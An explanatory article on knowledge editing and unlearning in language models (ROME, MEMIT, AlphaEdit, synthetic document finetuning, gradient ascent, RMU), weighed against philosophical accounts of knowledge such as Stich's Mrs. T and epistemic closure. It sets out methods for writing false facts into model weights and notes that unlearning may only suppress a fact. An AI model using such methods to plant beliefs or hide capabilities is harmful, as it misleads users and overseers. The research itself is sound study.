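# Whether edited or unlearned facts in language models behave the way knowledge would

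## How is a fact changed or removed in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. After training on a very large body of writing, it can complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and people commonly say that the model knows where the Space Needle is. Researchers have built tools that target single facts like this one. Knowledge editing (or model editing) changes a model's answer about a chosen fact without retraining it from scratch, for example to correct an outdated answer. Unlearning makes a model stop giving certain information, such as private data, while it keeps the rest.

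The same tools also make it possible to test whether a model's contents behave like knowledge. A person who learns that the Space Needle has moved to Paris can restate the news in other words and work out what follows from it. If an edited model gives the new answer but can do neither, then either its contents shouldn't be called "knowledge" or the editing tool is flawed. Judging which requires some understanding of what the tools do.

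### The key-value picture

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It represents each token by a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and updates these states through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to a token's state, and then a feed-forward network, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), adds a result computed from that token's state alone. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the final token's state. Because attention uses no information from later tokens, the state at "Needle" reflects "The Space Needle" but not the question that follows.

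An MLP consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. The first matrix and the function turn the incoming hidden state into a longer list of numbers, k. The second matrix, W, turns k into the output m = Wk, which the model adds to the hidden state.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that a feed-forward layer works as a memory. In their account, each row of the layer's first matrix is a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and the matching row of the second is a value that raises the probability of certain next tokens. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and had graduate students examine the 25 text prefixes that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as text about television shows. But the layer's output blends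 many memories rather than retrieving a single fact. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every single memory in it.

Editing methods use a coarser version of the picture. They write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object (Space Needle, is in, Seattle) and treat the whole matrix W as a table that maps a key vector representing the subject to a value vector representing the subject's properties. Researchers dispute whether such a table holds knowledge. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* that it holds only patterns of token expression.

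### One edit, step by step

The best-known editing method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). For example, an edit might aim to make the model answer that the Space Needle is in Paris.

The first step is to locate the fact in the model. Meng and colleagues ran the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements. They added noise to the subject's tokens, which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and then restored one hidden state at a time to its original value. Restoring only the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the MLPs mattered much more than attention (a peak of 6.6 points against 1.6). ROME therefore targets one middle-layer MLP at the subject's last token, here "Needle".

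The editor next computes the key. It runs the model on the subject's name with a number of short random texts placed before it, records the list k inside the chosen MLP at "Needle" each time, and averages the results. This step does not use the relation.

The value encodes the relation. Without changing the weights yet, the editor uses gradient descent to search for this value, an output m that would make the model answer "Paris" if the MLP produced it at "Needle". A second term in the objective penalises any change in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the edit changes the tower's location without changing what kind of thing it is.

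What remains is to change W so that the key yields the new value. In the notation of Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, the editor needs a change Δ for which (W + Δ)k = m. Many matrices satisfy this. The simplest choice is

Δ = (m − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk),

a column of numbers times a row of numbers, which is what "rank-one" means. ROME puts C⁻¹k in place of k in the row and divides by (C⁻¹k)ᵀk. Here C describes how keys vary and correlate in a sample of Wikipedia text, and the correction keeps the average disturbance to other keys as small as possible. If keys are uncorrelated and vary equally in all directions, the two formulas agree.

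### The same edit in two dimensions

In a small example, each key and output has only two numbers. The first output number favours "Seattle" and the second "Paris", and W has the rows (1, 1/3) and (0, 0). The Space Needle's key is (1, 0), so the old output is (1, 0), which favours Seattle. The edit should produce (0, 1), which favours Paris, so the output must change by (−1, 1). With uncorrelated keys, the formula gives a Δ with the rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The edited matrix then sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended.

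A second Seattle tower has the key (0.8, 0.6), and its old output was also (1, 0). Multiplying Δ by its key gives (−0.8, 0.8), which is 0.8 of the change meant for the Space Needle, so the new output is (0.2, 0.8). The edit has unintentionally moved the second tower to Paris too. A third key, (0, 1), receives no change. If it belongs to a question about which landmark a visitor to Seattle should see, the answer should change because the Space Needle is no longer in Seattle, but the edit leaves it the same.

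So an edit spreads to other keys according to their similarity to the edited key, and the formula takes no account of whether one fact implies another. ROME's correction changes how much of the edit each key receives, but it still ignores implication. If the two coordinates of typical keys correlate at 0.5, the second tower receives 0.5 of the change instead of 0.8, but the third key now receives −0.5 of it. The correction lowers the average disturbance but shifts some of it to the third key.

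Because information flows only forward through the text, the model produces the same key at "Needle" for every question that opens with "The Space Needle". The whole change therefore applies to all of these questions, whether they concern the tower's city, height or architect.

A two-dimensional toy example proves little about a real model, where keys have thousands of numbers, similar keys may well belong to related subjects, and later layers process the altered output further. But the interference also arises beyond this example. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) derives the same result for long series of edits, which leave other facts untouched if the representations are perfectly orthogonal, meaning they do not overlap at all, and interfere with them otherwise.

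### Thousands of edits

MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), writes thousands of facts at once, whereas ROME writes one at a time. MEMIT computes the weight change Δ that minimizes the total squared error over the new and old keys, so individual edits need not be exact, and it spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model). After MEMIT made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the edited answer in 96.7% of cases, compared with 21.0% after ROME made the same edits one after another.

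*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a constraint. It uses 100,000 Wikipedia triples to estimate which directions the keys of existing facts occupy, and allows only changes that have no effect along those directions. This protects the keys it covers exactly, but doesn't limit the effect on other keys. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the editor protects the second tower's key, (0.8, 0.6). The change must then act only along the perpendicular direction, (0.6, −0.8), so it has to be larger to deliver the full edit at (1, 0). Leaving out a damping term in the real method, the unprotected third key receives −4/3 of the change made at (1, 0).

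Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed AlphaEdit's main editing scores at the original scale but found that performance degraded after around 5,000 edits.

### The three standard scores

Researchers grade an edit on reliability, generality and locality. Reliability is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the prompt used to make the edit. Generality is the same share for rewordings of that prompt. Locality measures whether facts that the edit should not affect stay the same. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) defines it as the rate at which the edited model's answers to out-of-scope questions match those of the original model. Many papers call these three measures efficacy, generalization and specificity.

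Much of the evidence comes from CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that Meng and colleagues assembled for the ROME paper. It measures locality by testing facts closely related to the edited one. After an edit that changes the Space Needle's location, for example, it would test whether the model still gives the right location for other things in Seattle. In the table below, the number in brackets is the same model's locality score before any edit.

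| Method and model | Edits in the model at once | Reliability (%) | Generality (%) | Locality (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 1 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 (78.1) | Meng and colleagues |
| ROME, GPT-J | 1 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 (83.0) | Meng and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning of one layer, GPT-J | 1 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 (83.0) | Meng and colleagues |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 2,000 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 (83.1) | Fang and colleagues |
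| MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | 2,000 | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 (89.5) | Fang and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2,000 | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 (89.5) | Fang and colleagues |

The fine-tuning row shows why one score is not enough. Ordinary training on the single new statement produces a model that passes on reliability and generality but gets nearly nine in ten neighbours wrong, because it has learned to output "Paris" for almost any subject. According to its theorem, AlphaEdit leaves protected facts unchanged, but its locality still falls by more than 20 points, presumably because many of the neighbours lie outside what the Wikipedia sample protects.

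These numbers also come from lenient tests. CounterFact counts an edit as reliable if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one, so a model can pass and still write a third answer when it generates text freely. Other tests check the answer's tokens under teacher forcing, where the evaluator feeds in the correct answer and checks each token given the correct ones before it. A wrong first word therefore can't affect the second. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared teacher forcing with free generation and found that reliability fell for every method when the model wrote freely, most of all for the weaker ones. Some newer work, including *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), therefore treats freely written answers as a core measure.

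The models in these experiments are small by current standards. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), a recent comparison, still uses open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Editing requires access to the weights, which the developers of the largest commercial systems do not release.

### Two gentler ways to supply a fact

An editor can put the new fact in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. One such method, IKE, also retrieves worked examples to go with the fact. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of examples (copy, update and retain) that together show the model when to use the new fact and when to ignore it. The fact lasts only as long as the prompt does. This makes prompting a useful baseline, because it shows what the model can do with a statement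 in its prompt.

In document training, or synthetic document finetuning (SDF), a language model writes many varied documents, such as news items, encyclopedia entries and forum posts, that all take the new fact for granted. The editor then continues the target model's ordinary next-token training on these documents, without choosing a layer or computing a key. The fact appears in many wordings and alongside its consequences, much as facts do in pretraining. Separate experiments test whether this makes the fact behave more like knowledge.

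### Taking a fact out

Unlearning methods start with a forget set, which contains the material to remove, and usually a retain set, which contains ordinary material on which the model's behavior should not change.

Gradient ascent is the crudest way to remove a fact. It reverses normal training, adjusting the weights to make the text in the forget set less probable instead of more. The procedure has no built-in limit on how improbable the text becomes, so a long run can destroy the model's ability to produce coherent language. To prevent this, practitioners also train the model normally on the retain set.

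Preference-based variants adapt methods that train chat models on pairs of better and worse answers. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the answer to be forgotten as the worse one and supplies no better one. Its training updates shrink as the answer's probability falls below what the original model gave it, so the model collapses more slowly. Other variants use a refusal such as "I don't know" as the better answer.

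Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on hidden states. The trainer picks a layer and adjusts nearby weights until text from the forget set produces states close to a fixed random vector, while text from the retain set produces the same states as before. Later layers then receive noise instead of content from the forget-set text. Arguably, this blocks access to a fact without erasing it.

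Unlearning studies often use two test sets, TOFU and WMDP. TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) contains 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Experimenters train a model on the full set, have it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, and compare the result with a model never trained on those authors. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) contains multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that stand in for hazardous expertise. Each question has four options, so unlearning succeeds on this measure when accuracy falls to about 25%, the level of guessing, while scores on general tests stay about the same.

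The facts in TOFU were added to the model shortly before unlearning, in a brief training run on question-and-answer pairs. WMDP tests ordinary facts from pretraining, which appeared in many documents and wordings. A method that cleanly removes TOFU's facts may therefore have much less effect on WMDP's.

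## What behaviour would show that a model knows a fact?

After a successful edit, a model answers "Paris" when asked where the Space Needle is. Philosophers were asking what such an answer shows about a speaker's beliefs long before language models existed. Their standard case is Mrs. T, a woman who worked for Stephen Stich's family and whom he describes in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* (1983). She had followed politics closely in her youth, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In her seventies she began to lose her memory, although her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. Eventually she could not recall what a president does.

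Some weeks before she died, Stich asked her what had happened to McKinley, and she said that McKinley was assassinated. But she couldn't say whether McKinley was alive or dead. She didn't know what an assassination is, whether an assassinated person dies, or what dying is. When Stich repeated his first question, she gave the same confident answer.

Did Mrs. T believe that McKinley was assassinated? Almost everyone Stich asked said no.

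### What Mrs. T lacks

She still remembers the sentence, and in Stich's telling, which he admits is somewhat idealised, she can still reason. But she has lost the other beliefs about death, killing and presidents that gave the sentence its meaning.

Stich used the case of Mrs. T to argue against a theory that identifies a belief by its causal potential, meaning what it would do in combination with other beliefs the person might have. On that theory, Mrs. T still believes that McKinley was assassinated, because if her old memories came back, the sentence would combine with them as before and she would conclude that he is dead. Most people judge that she no longer believes it, so Stich concluded that whether someone believes something, in the everyday sense, depends on which related beliefs they actually have.

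Unlike Mrs. T, an edited model still has plenty of information related to the fact in question, such as facts about Paris, France and towers. If it says the Space Needle is in Paris and then says it is in the United States, it has not connected the new fact to the old ones. Under the causal theory, Mrs. T has her belief but this model would not have one, because the new fact fails to combine with facts that are already there. A failure to draw consequences is therefore stronger evidence against belief in an edited model than it was in Mrs. T.

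Stich's invented character Paul is a closer match for an edited model. Paul accidentally acquires a single sentence from a science of the distant future: "Hydrogen atoms are single-petaled superheterodyning negentropy flowers." He sometimes says it aloud. Stich thinks that by everyday standards this hardly counts as a belief. Other cases are less clear. When Stich's eight-year-old son asserted that E = mc², Stich was strongly inclined to think that the boy's belief was very different from a physicist's. The boy needed many more beliefs about physics, which he could acquire gradually. There is no obvious point at which he would come to share the physicist's belief, which is a reason to report a model's results as scores instead of a single pass or fail.

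Stich also warned that people's judgments about such cases shift with the wording of the question, and he did not want to rest his argument on them alone. The case of Mrs. T is good evidence that someone can repeat a sentence without believing what it says, but it is much weaker evidence about how many related beliefs they would need in order to believe it.

### Belief, knowledge and a correct answer

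Stich's question was about belief, but it also bears on knowledge. On the usual view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* sets out, a person can know only what they believe. So if Mrs. T doesn't believe that McKinley was assassinated, she doesn't know it either.

Colin Radford's example of Albert challenges this view. Albert takes a quiz on English history and thinks he doesn't know when Queen Elizabeth died. He answers 1603, believing it to be a guess, and is right. He also gets most of the other questions right, including many he thought he couldn't answer. Radford argued that Albert knows the date without believing it, since his correct answers show that he once learned these facts and never forgot them. Others reply that Albert has a tacit belief, or that he lacks the justification that knowledge requires. There is some evidence that ordinary speakers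 lean towards Radford's reading.

Albert's case is most relevant to unlearning, because a model that replies "I don't know" after unlearning may still have the fact and have lost only the willingness or confidence to state it. Mrs. T's case illustrates the corresponding worry about editing, that a model may produce the right words without knowing the fact.

Some philosophers also recognise a much less demanding, "lightweight" sense of "know". If a teacher asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the natural reply counts everyone who answers "Vienna", whatever their reasons. People often use the word this way about language models, and in this sense a high reliability score would be enough to show that a model knows a fact. But even the lightweight sense requires a true belief, so it doesn't obviously cover Mrs. T. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,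 most philosophers who accept the lightweight sense also accept a stronger one, which is what theories of knowledge are mainly about.

### Five definitions applied to models

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, took five accounts of knowledge from philosophy and worked out what each would mean for a language model:

- Knowledge is true belief, provided the belief is of a demanding kind that they call belief-plus. They take this account from Crispin Sartwell.
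- Knowledge is justified true belief. They attribute this to Robert Nozick.
- Knowledge is a basic state of its own and not a compound of belief and other ingredients. This is Timothy Williamson's view.
- Knowledge is belief that arises from intellectual virtue, as Linda Zagzebski holds.
- Knowledge is belief that supports correct predictions. They attribute this to J. L. Austin.

Virtue and justification are hard to judge from a model's answers, because they concern how the model came to hold a belief. Williamson's view is harder still to test, since he denies that anyone can break knowledge down into simpler conditions to check one by one. An experimenter can, however, turn the true-belief and predictive definitions into lists of questions.

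Belief-plus has three conditions. A model M believes-plus a statement p if and only if

1. M believes p;
2. for every statement q that p implies, M believes q;
3. M believes nothing that contradicts p.

On the true-belief definition, M knows p if p is true and M believes-plus p.

Condition 2 is very strong. "The Space Needle is in Seattle" implies "The Space Needle is in Seattle or the Moon is made of cheese", and any other statement could follow the "or". In standard logic, every statement also implies every logical truth, including those nobody has proved yet. Nobody has all these beliefs, so on this definition nobody believes-plus or knows anything.

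Condition 3 is needed to rule out a model that agrees with every statement it is given. Such a model agrees with p and with everything p implies, so it meets conditions 1 and 2, but it also agrees that p is false. A practical test therefore needs questions where the right answer is "no" as well as questions where it is "yes".

The predictive definition weakens condition 2 by requiring the model to get only the relevant consequences right. This is much closer to how people judge each other's knowledge, but the experimenter has to decide which consequences are relevant, and a lenient choice could let almost any model pass.

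The attribution to Austin doesn't hold up well. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin (1911—1960)*, his 1946 paper "Other Minds" compares "I know" with "I promise". Someone who says "I know" gives others their word rather than describing a mental state. The paper contains no predictive definition of knowledge, and the line that Fierro and colleagues quote from it concerns knowledge of other people's feelings. One of Austin's views does support the restriction to relevant consequences, though. He thought the precautions a person must take before claiming to know something need only be reasonable for present purposes. Someone who says the bird in the garden is a goldfinch should be able to explain how they can tell, but they don't have to rule out every conceivable mistake.

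### The platypus

Fierro and colleagues tried out their definitions on an unedited Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using a fact about the platypus. The model met the predictive definition but not the strict true-belief one.

The same model can fail a strict definition of knowledge and pass a looser one. Suppose a model answers correctly that platypuses are mammals, lay eggs, have hair, feed their young on milk and have backbones, but also answers that no mammal lays eggs. Its answers about egg-laying imply that platypuses are not mammals, which contradicts its first answer. That one contradiction makes the model fail the strict definition, however many other questions it answers correctly. The model passes if the experimenter only requires correct answers about hair, milk and backbones.

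Plenty of people would make the same slip. Few of their friends would conclude that they don't know that platypuses are mammals.

One worked example on one small model is little evidence of how often ordinary facts fail. It does show that a model can fail the strict definition of knowledge on a fact that nobody has edited. Researchers who applied that definition only to edited facts would find failures and might blame the edit, even though an ordinary fact in the same model would have failed too. It is more useful to test edited and ordinary facts with the same questions and compare the results.

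### Does knowing a fact mean knowing what follows from it?

Condition 2 is a version of closure, the philosophical principle that anyone who knows or believes something also knows or believes what follows from it. Most philosophers accept some form of closure, but which form one uses matters a great deal here.

Alspector-Kelly, in *Epistemic Closure*, starts with the simplest version of the closure principle: if you know P, and P implies Q, then you know Q. He finds it too strong, because you may have no idea that P implies Q. An older repair requires that you also know that P implies Q. But you might know both things and never infer Q from them, or believe Q out of wishful thinking. He settles on the principle that if you know P, and believe Q because P implies it, then you know Q.

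Under this careful version, a knower who comes to believe Q by that route knows Q, but a knower need not get that far. A model that knows the Space Needle is in Seattle but never works out that it is in Washington State is therefore consistent with the principle. So closure, in the form philosophers defend, doesn't support a test that counts every missing consequence as a failure.

The case of Mrs. T gives better support, because it shows that someone who can draw none of the obvious consequences of a sentence doesn't believe it. This is a reason to test a good number of obvious consequences, but not to demand all of them. The older version of closure also suggests a control. Before marking a model down for failing to say that the Space Needle is now in France, the experimenter should check that it knows Paris is in France.

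### Philosophers who reject closure

Two philosophers went further and argued that even careful forms of closure fail. One of them, Nozick, is an odd choice to represent justified true belief, because his own theory, from 1981, is about tracking the truth. It holds that to know P, you must be disposed not to believe P if it were false. In a footnote, Fierro and colleagues also present Edmund Gettier as replying to Nozick, although Gettier's article against justified true belief came out in 1963.

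Nozick argues that you can know something without knowing everything that follows from it. You know that you have hands, because if you had lost them in an accident you would have noticed. Having hands implies that you are not a handless brain in a vat, fed false experiences by a machine. But if you were such a brain, everything would seem just as it does now, and you would still believe that you weren't. Your belief that you are not a brain in a vat therefore fails to track the truth, so on his account it is not knowledge.

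In an example from Fred Dretske, you see a zebra at the zoo and know that it is a zebra. It follows that the animal is not a mule cleverly disguised as a zebra. But you haven't washed the animal or tested its DNA, and a disguised mule would look the same to you. Dretske concludes that you know it is a zebra without knowing that it is not a disguised mule.

The main objection to these views is that they have very strange consequences. A person would have to claim to know that she has hands while admitting that, for all she knows, she is a brain in a vat with no hands. Saul Kripke found a worse case for Nozick. A county has fake barns that look just like real ones, except that only real barns are red. A visitor sees a red barn. If it weren't a red barn, it wouldn't look like one, so her belief that it is a red barn tracks the truth. But if it weren't a barn, it would be a fake of some other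 colour, and she would still take it for a barn. Nozick's original condition therefore implies that she knows it is a red barn but doesn't know it is a barn. Defenders can repair this by taking into account how she reached each belief, but most philosophers today reject the tracking condition.

Much of this dispute doesn't matter for testing language models, because the critics agree that closure usually holds. Their counterexamples involve disguised mules and brains in vats, and nobody tests a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris by asking whether the tower there is a hologram. A test that required every consequence of a fact would include such questions, and Dretske would be right to object to it. But neither he nor Nozick gives a reason to excuse a model that says the Space Needle is in Paris and still says it is in the United States.

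### When the answer needs several facts

Chains of reasoning raise a separate difficulty, because the risk of error grows with each uncertain premise. Suppose that knowing a statement requires it to be at least 85% probable on your evidence. Two independent statements that are each 90% probable meet that threshold, but a conclusion that needs both may be only 81% probable. You could then know both premises without knowing the conclusion. Alspector-Kelly gives the example of an author who knows each of the thousands of claims in her book but admits that at least one is probably wrong, so she can't know that they are all true.

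Some philosophers respond by keeping closure for inferences from one premise and giving it up for inferences from several. But "I know P and I know Q, but I don't know that both are true" sounds as strange as the claim about hands. A long chain of single-premise inferences is also risky, because each step adds a small chance of a mistake in reasoning.

The same arithmetic applies to multi-hop questions, which require two or more facts in a chain. If a model gets each fact right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get both facts in a two-step chain right 81% of the time, and all four in a four-step chain 66% of the time. The parallel is loose, because these are error rates and not probabilities on someone's evidence. Still, a model can know the individual facts well and fail about a third of its four-step questions. A low multi-hop score for edited facts is therefore informative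 only when compared with the score for ordinary facts in chains of the same length.

### Experts disagree about whether models know anything

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed about 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 54% said that language models do not know things and 11% said that they do. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 31% saying they do not and 34% saying they do. The remaining 35% of each group gave neither answer.

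The survey had few respondents in each group, so each percentage has a wide margin of error. The two professions may also have had different ideas of knowledge in mind. A computer scientist thinking of the Vienna quiz and a philosopher thinking of justification could agree about everything a model does and still answer the survey differently. The survey is a good reason not to treat "models know facts" as either obvious or absurd, but it doesn't show which behaviour would change the respondents' minds.

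Asking models whether they know a fact wouldn't settle the question either. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) put 13,000 questions about knowledge and belief to fifteen models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found that the models had no firm grasp of the rule that only true things can be known. The models were also better at confirming true statements when the question included a phrase such as "I know" (92.1% correct, against 85.7% without one). Newer models may well do better. But how well a model handles the words "know" and "believe" doesn't show whether its facts are well connected.

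### Most edited facts are false

A more basic problem with asking whether edited facts are knowledge is that nearly all philosophers agree nobody can know something false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people who were sure that Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 US presidential election. Some would say afterwards that they "knew" she would win, but most philosophers treat that as exaggeration. Allan Hazlett has argued from such usage that "know" does not require truth, but few philosophers have agreed.

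Editing researchers mostly install false statements, because a model can't have picked those up in pretraining. Since knowledge must be true, we can tell without an experiment that no edited fact from a test set like CounterFact is knowledge, however well the model rewords it and reasons with it.

The experiments test whether an edited fact plays the same role in a model as a known fact. A false belief can play that role completely. Someone convinced on election night in 2016 that Clinton had won could have said so in many ways, would have inferred that the next president would be a woman, and might have made plans on that basis. Nothing in their reasoning would have shown that the belief was false. It therefore makes sense to test for this role with false statements, but passing does not prove knowledge.

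False statements make the tests harder, though. Ordinary facts in a model are consistent with the other facts it has learned. An edit that places the Space Needle in Paris conflicts with what else the model has learned about the tower, such as its construction for a world's fair in Seattle, and it is often unclear which of these other beliefs should change. An edited fact can fail a test because the edit was shallow, or because the rest of the model contains good evidence against it. A person who read in one newspaper that the Space Needle had moved to Paris would also have good reason to doubt it.

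An edit also supplies an answer without any reason to accept it. The Rebus Community's *The Analysis of Knowledge* recounts Socrates' view in Plato's *Meno* that knowledge differs from correct opinion because an account of the reason why ties it down. Nozick's tracking condition also requires knowledge to depend on the facts. If the Space Needle were in Portland, the training text would have reflected that, and an unedited model would presumably answer "Portland". After a false edit, the model's answer depends instead on what the editor chose to type. An edit that corrects an outdated answer comes closer to meeting the condition, because its statement is true and a careful editor would have typed something else if the facts had been different. Such an edit could in principle give a model knowledge, much as a reliable friend can give it to a person.

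### Five properties and their tests

None of the five definitions is a usable test by itself. Belief-plus is too strict even for people, and the predictive definition depends on which consequences the experimenter chooses. But the cases above suggest properties that a known fact normally has, and researchers can compare edited and ordinary facts on each one.

A model that knows a fact can state it however the question is worded, and can also state its obvious consequences. Fierro and colleagues point out that editing researchers already test for both, using paraphrases of the edited statement and questions about related facts. A model that knows a fact can also combine it with other facts when reasoning, which Mrs. T could not do with her sentence.

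Withstanding challenge is harder to define. Austin's birdwatcher can answer "How do you know it's a goldfinch?" and doesn't give up the claim merely because someone asks. But knowing P surely doesn't entitle you to ignore all future evidence against it, although some philosophers have worried that it would, since any evidence against a truth must be misleading. A good test therefore separates pressure from evidence. A model that drops a fact because a user expresses doubt holds it weakly, but dropping it after reading a sound argument may be reasonable.

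The last property concerns loss. If a person has really lost a fact, neither questions from a new angle nor reminders about something else will bring it back. Albert's case shows why a refusal or an "I don't know" doesn't establish that a model has lost a fact. In the strictest version of this test, researchers briefly train the model on some of the removed facts and then ask about held-out facts, which are removed facts that were not in that training and can't be inferred from it.

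| Property of a known fact | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stable under rewording | Ask for the fact in other words, in reverse, or in the negative | After an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris: "Which city would you visit to see the Space Needle?" |
| Drives consequences | Ask about other facts that should change with it | "Which country is the Space Needle in?" |
| Usable in reasoning | Ask multi-hop questions that chain it with other facts | "Which river runs through the city where the Space Needle stands?" |
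| Withstands challenge | Express doubt, or offer arguments of varying quality, and see whether the answer holds | "Are you sure? I thought it was in Seattle." |
| Absent once lost | After unlearning, ask indirect questions, or run a relearning test with held-out facts | After a model unlearns where the Space Needle is: retrain it briefly on other removed facts, then ask for the tower's location |

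## Does an edited fact hold when the question is reworded, reversed or negated?

Edited facts usually survive simple paraphrase. ROME scored 96% to 99% on CounterFact's reworded prompts when it made one edit at a time, and tests on newer models give similar results. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025), Xie, Cao and colleagues edited the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and tested it on reworded prompts, using cases they had picked for being difficult in another respect. The model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 94.9% of cases after editing with ROME, 94.1% with MEMIT and 83.9% with AlphaEdit.

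The rewordings are mild, though. A typical one replaces "The capital of Canada is" with "Canada's capital is". Both versions name the subject with the same word and stop just before the answer. ROME ties its edit to the subject's name, so the edit takes effect at "Canada" either way. *But is it really in Rome*, a forum post on the limits of ROME, describes the method's scope similarly. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the new location appears in new sentences that include the subject's tokens.

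The design nearly guarantees a high paraphrase score, so a high score is weak evidence that the model has learned the fact. Harder tests change something the edit depends on, such as the words for the subject, the form of the answer, or the order in which the subject and answer appear.

### Other words for the subject or the answer

Niu and colleagues used ROME on GPT-2 XL to replace "dentist" with "lawyer" in a sentence about whom to see for a toothache. The edited model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" and for "odontalgia", the medical term. A person who believed that lawyers treat toothaches would recommend a lawyer in all three cases. In the model, "toothache" and "tooth pain" presumably produce keys so different that little of the edit carries over.

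An edit to grammar followed the same pattern. Niu and colleagues made the model continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The model then made the same mistake in sentences about authors near dancers but not in sentences about pilots near dancers, so the edit was tied to the word "authors".

Niu and colleagues tested whether an edit holds when the subject stays the same but the answer takes a different form. They edited people's fields of work, for instance changing the Greek philosopher Anaxagoras's field from philosophy to linguistics, and then had the model complete a sentence that begins "Anaxagoras is a". The edit passed if the model gave "linguist" a higher probability than "philosopher". Over 568 such edits, GPT-2 XL passed 52.4% of the time and LLaMA-2 7B passed 58.4%. On the edited prompts themselves, the two models had scored 99.8% and 100%.

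The toothache example and this score are evidence of different weaknesses, although Niu and colleagues present both as tests of synonymy. "Anaxagoras" is the same name in both sentences, so the key should match, and the problem is more likely in the value. The editor searched for an output that would make "linguistics" probable after "works in the field of", and that search did not reward "linguist".

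A score of 52% is hard to interpret. Niu and colleagues give no score for the unedited models, so some of the passes may be cases where the model never linked the person to the old occupation. Some of the failures may also not strictly contradict the edit, even though the model hasn't followed it through. A model that still prefers "philosopher" could be right, because a person can work in linguistics and still be a famous philosopher, and the dataset behind the test allows one person to have several fields of work.

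### Reversal

If Canada's capital were now Rome, anyone who understood that would also accept that Rome is the capital of Canada. Niu and colleagues tested edited facts about capitals in both directions. An edit passed if the model gave the new answer to the reversed prompt a higher probability than the old one.

| Edited statement (example) | Test prompt | Number of edits | GPT-2 XL passes (%) | LLaMA-2 7B passes (%) |
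|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Canada is Rome | "Rome is the capital of" | 703 | 25.2 | 33.6 |
| Ottawa is the capital of Italy | "The capital of Italy is" | 234 | 23.7 | 33.4 |

On the prompts used for the edits, the same models scored between 96.4% and 100%.

The test in the first row is arguably unfair. The edit makes Rome the capital of Canada but doesn't specify that Italy has lost its capital. A sensible person who accepted the new fact might still complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Niu and colleagues assume that each capital belongs to exactly one country, but that assumption isn't part of the edit.

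But this objection mostly doesn't apply to the second row. Countries rarely have two capitals, so if Ottawa is the capital of Italy, then "The capital of Italy is" should continue with "Ottawa". If the ambiguity about Rome were the main reason for the failures, scores in the second row should be clearly better than in the first, but they are almost identical. In one printed example, GPT-2 XL also still called Ottawa the capital of Canada after the edit had made Rome the capital, which is wrong under any reading of the edit.

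One would expect this failure, given where ROME makes its edit. The edit takes effect when the model processes the name "Canada", which the prompt "Rome is the capital of" doesn't contain, and nothing in the procedure links the new answer back to the subject.

Other researchers have found the same weakness in other methods. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) introduced BAKE, a benchmark for reversed edits, and reported serious deficiencies in most existing methods. The "reversal curse" is the name for a similar failure in unedited models. According to *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025), every editing algorithm suffers from it.

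In the BAKE experiments, putting the new fact in the prompt instead of the weights somewhat reduced failures on reversed questions. The model can then attend from "Rome" to the mention of Canada in the prompt. So at least part of the failure comes from how the editor delivers the fact, not from a general inability to reverse a statement.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) supports the explanation in terms of keys with a different type of model. Diffusion language models fill in missing words anywhere in a passage, so an experimenter can leave the gap at the start of the sentence instead of the end. The paper argues that even where a model's architecture allows this reverse question, an update fitted to one key can fail to activate when the question starts from the other end of the statement. It proposes constructing keys from both ends and installing both.

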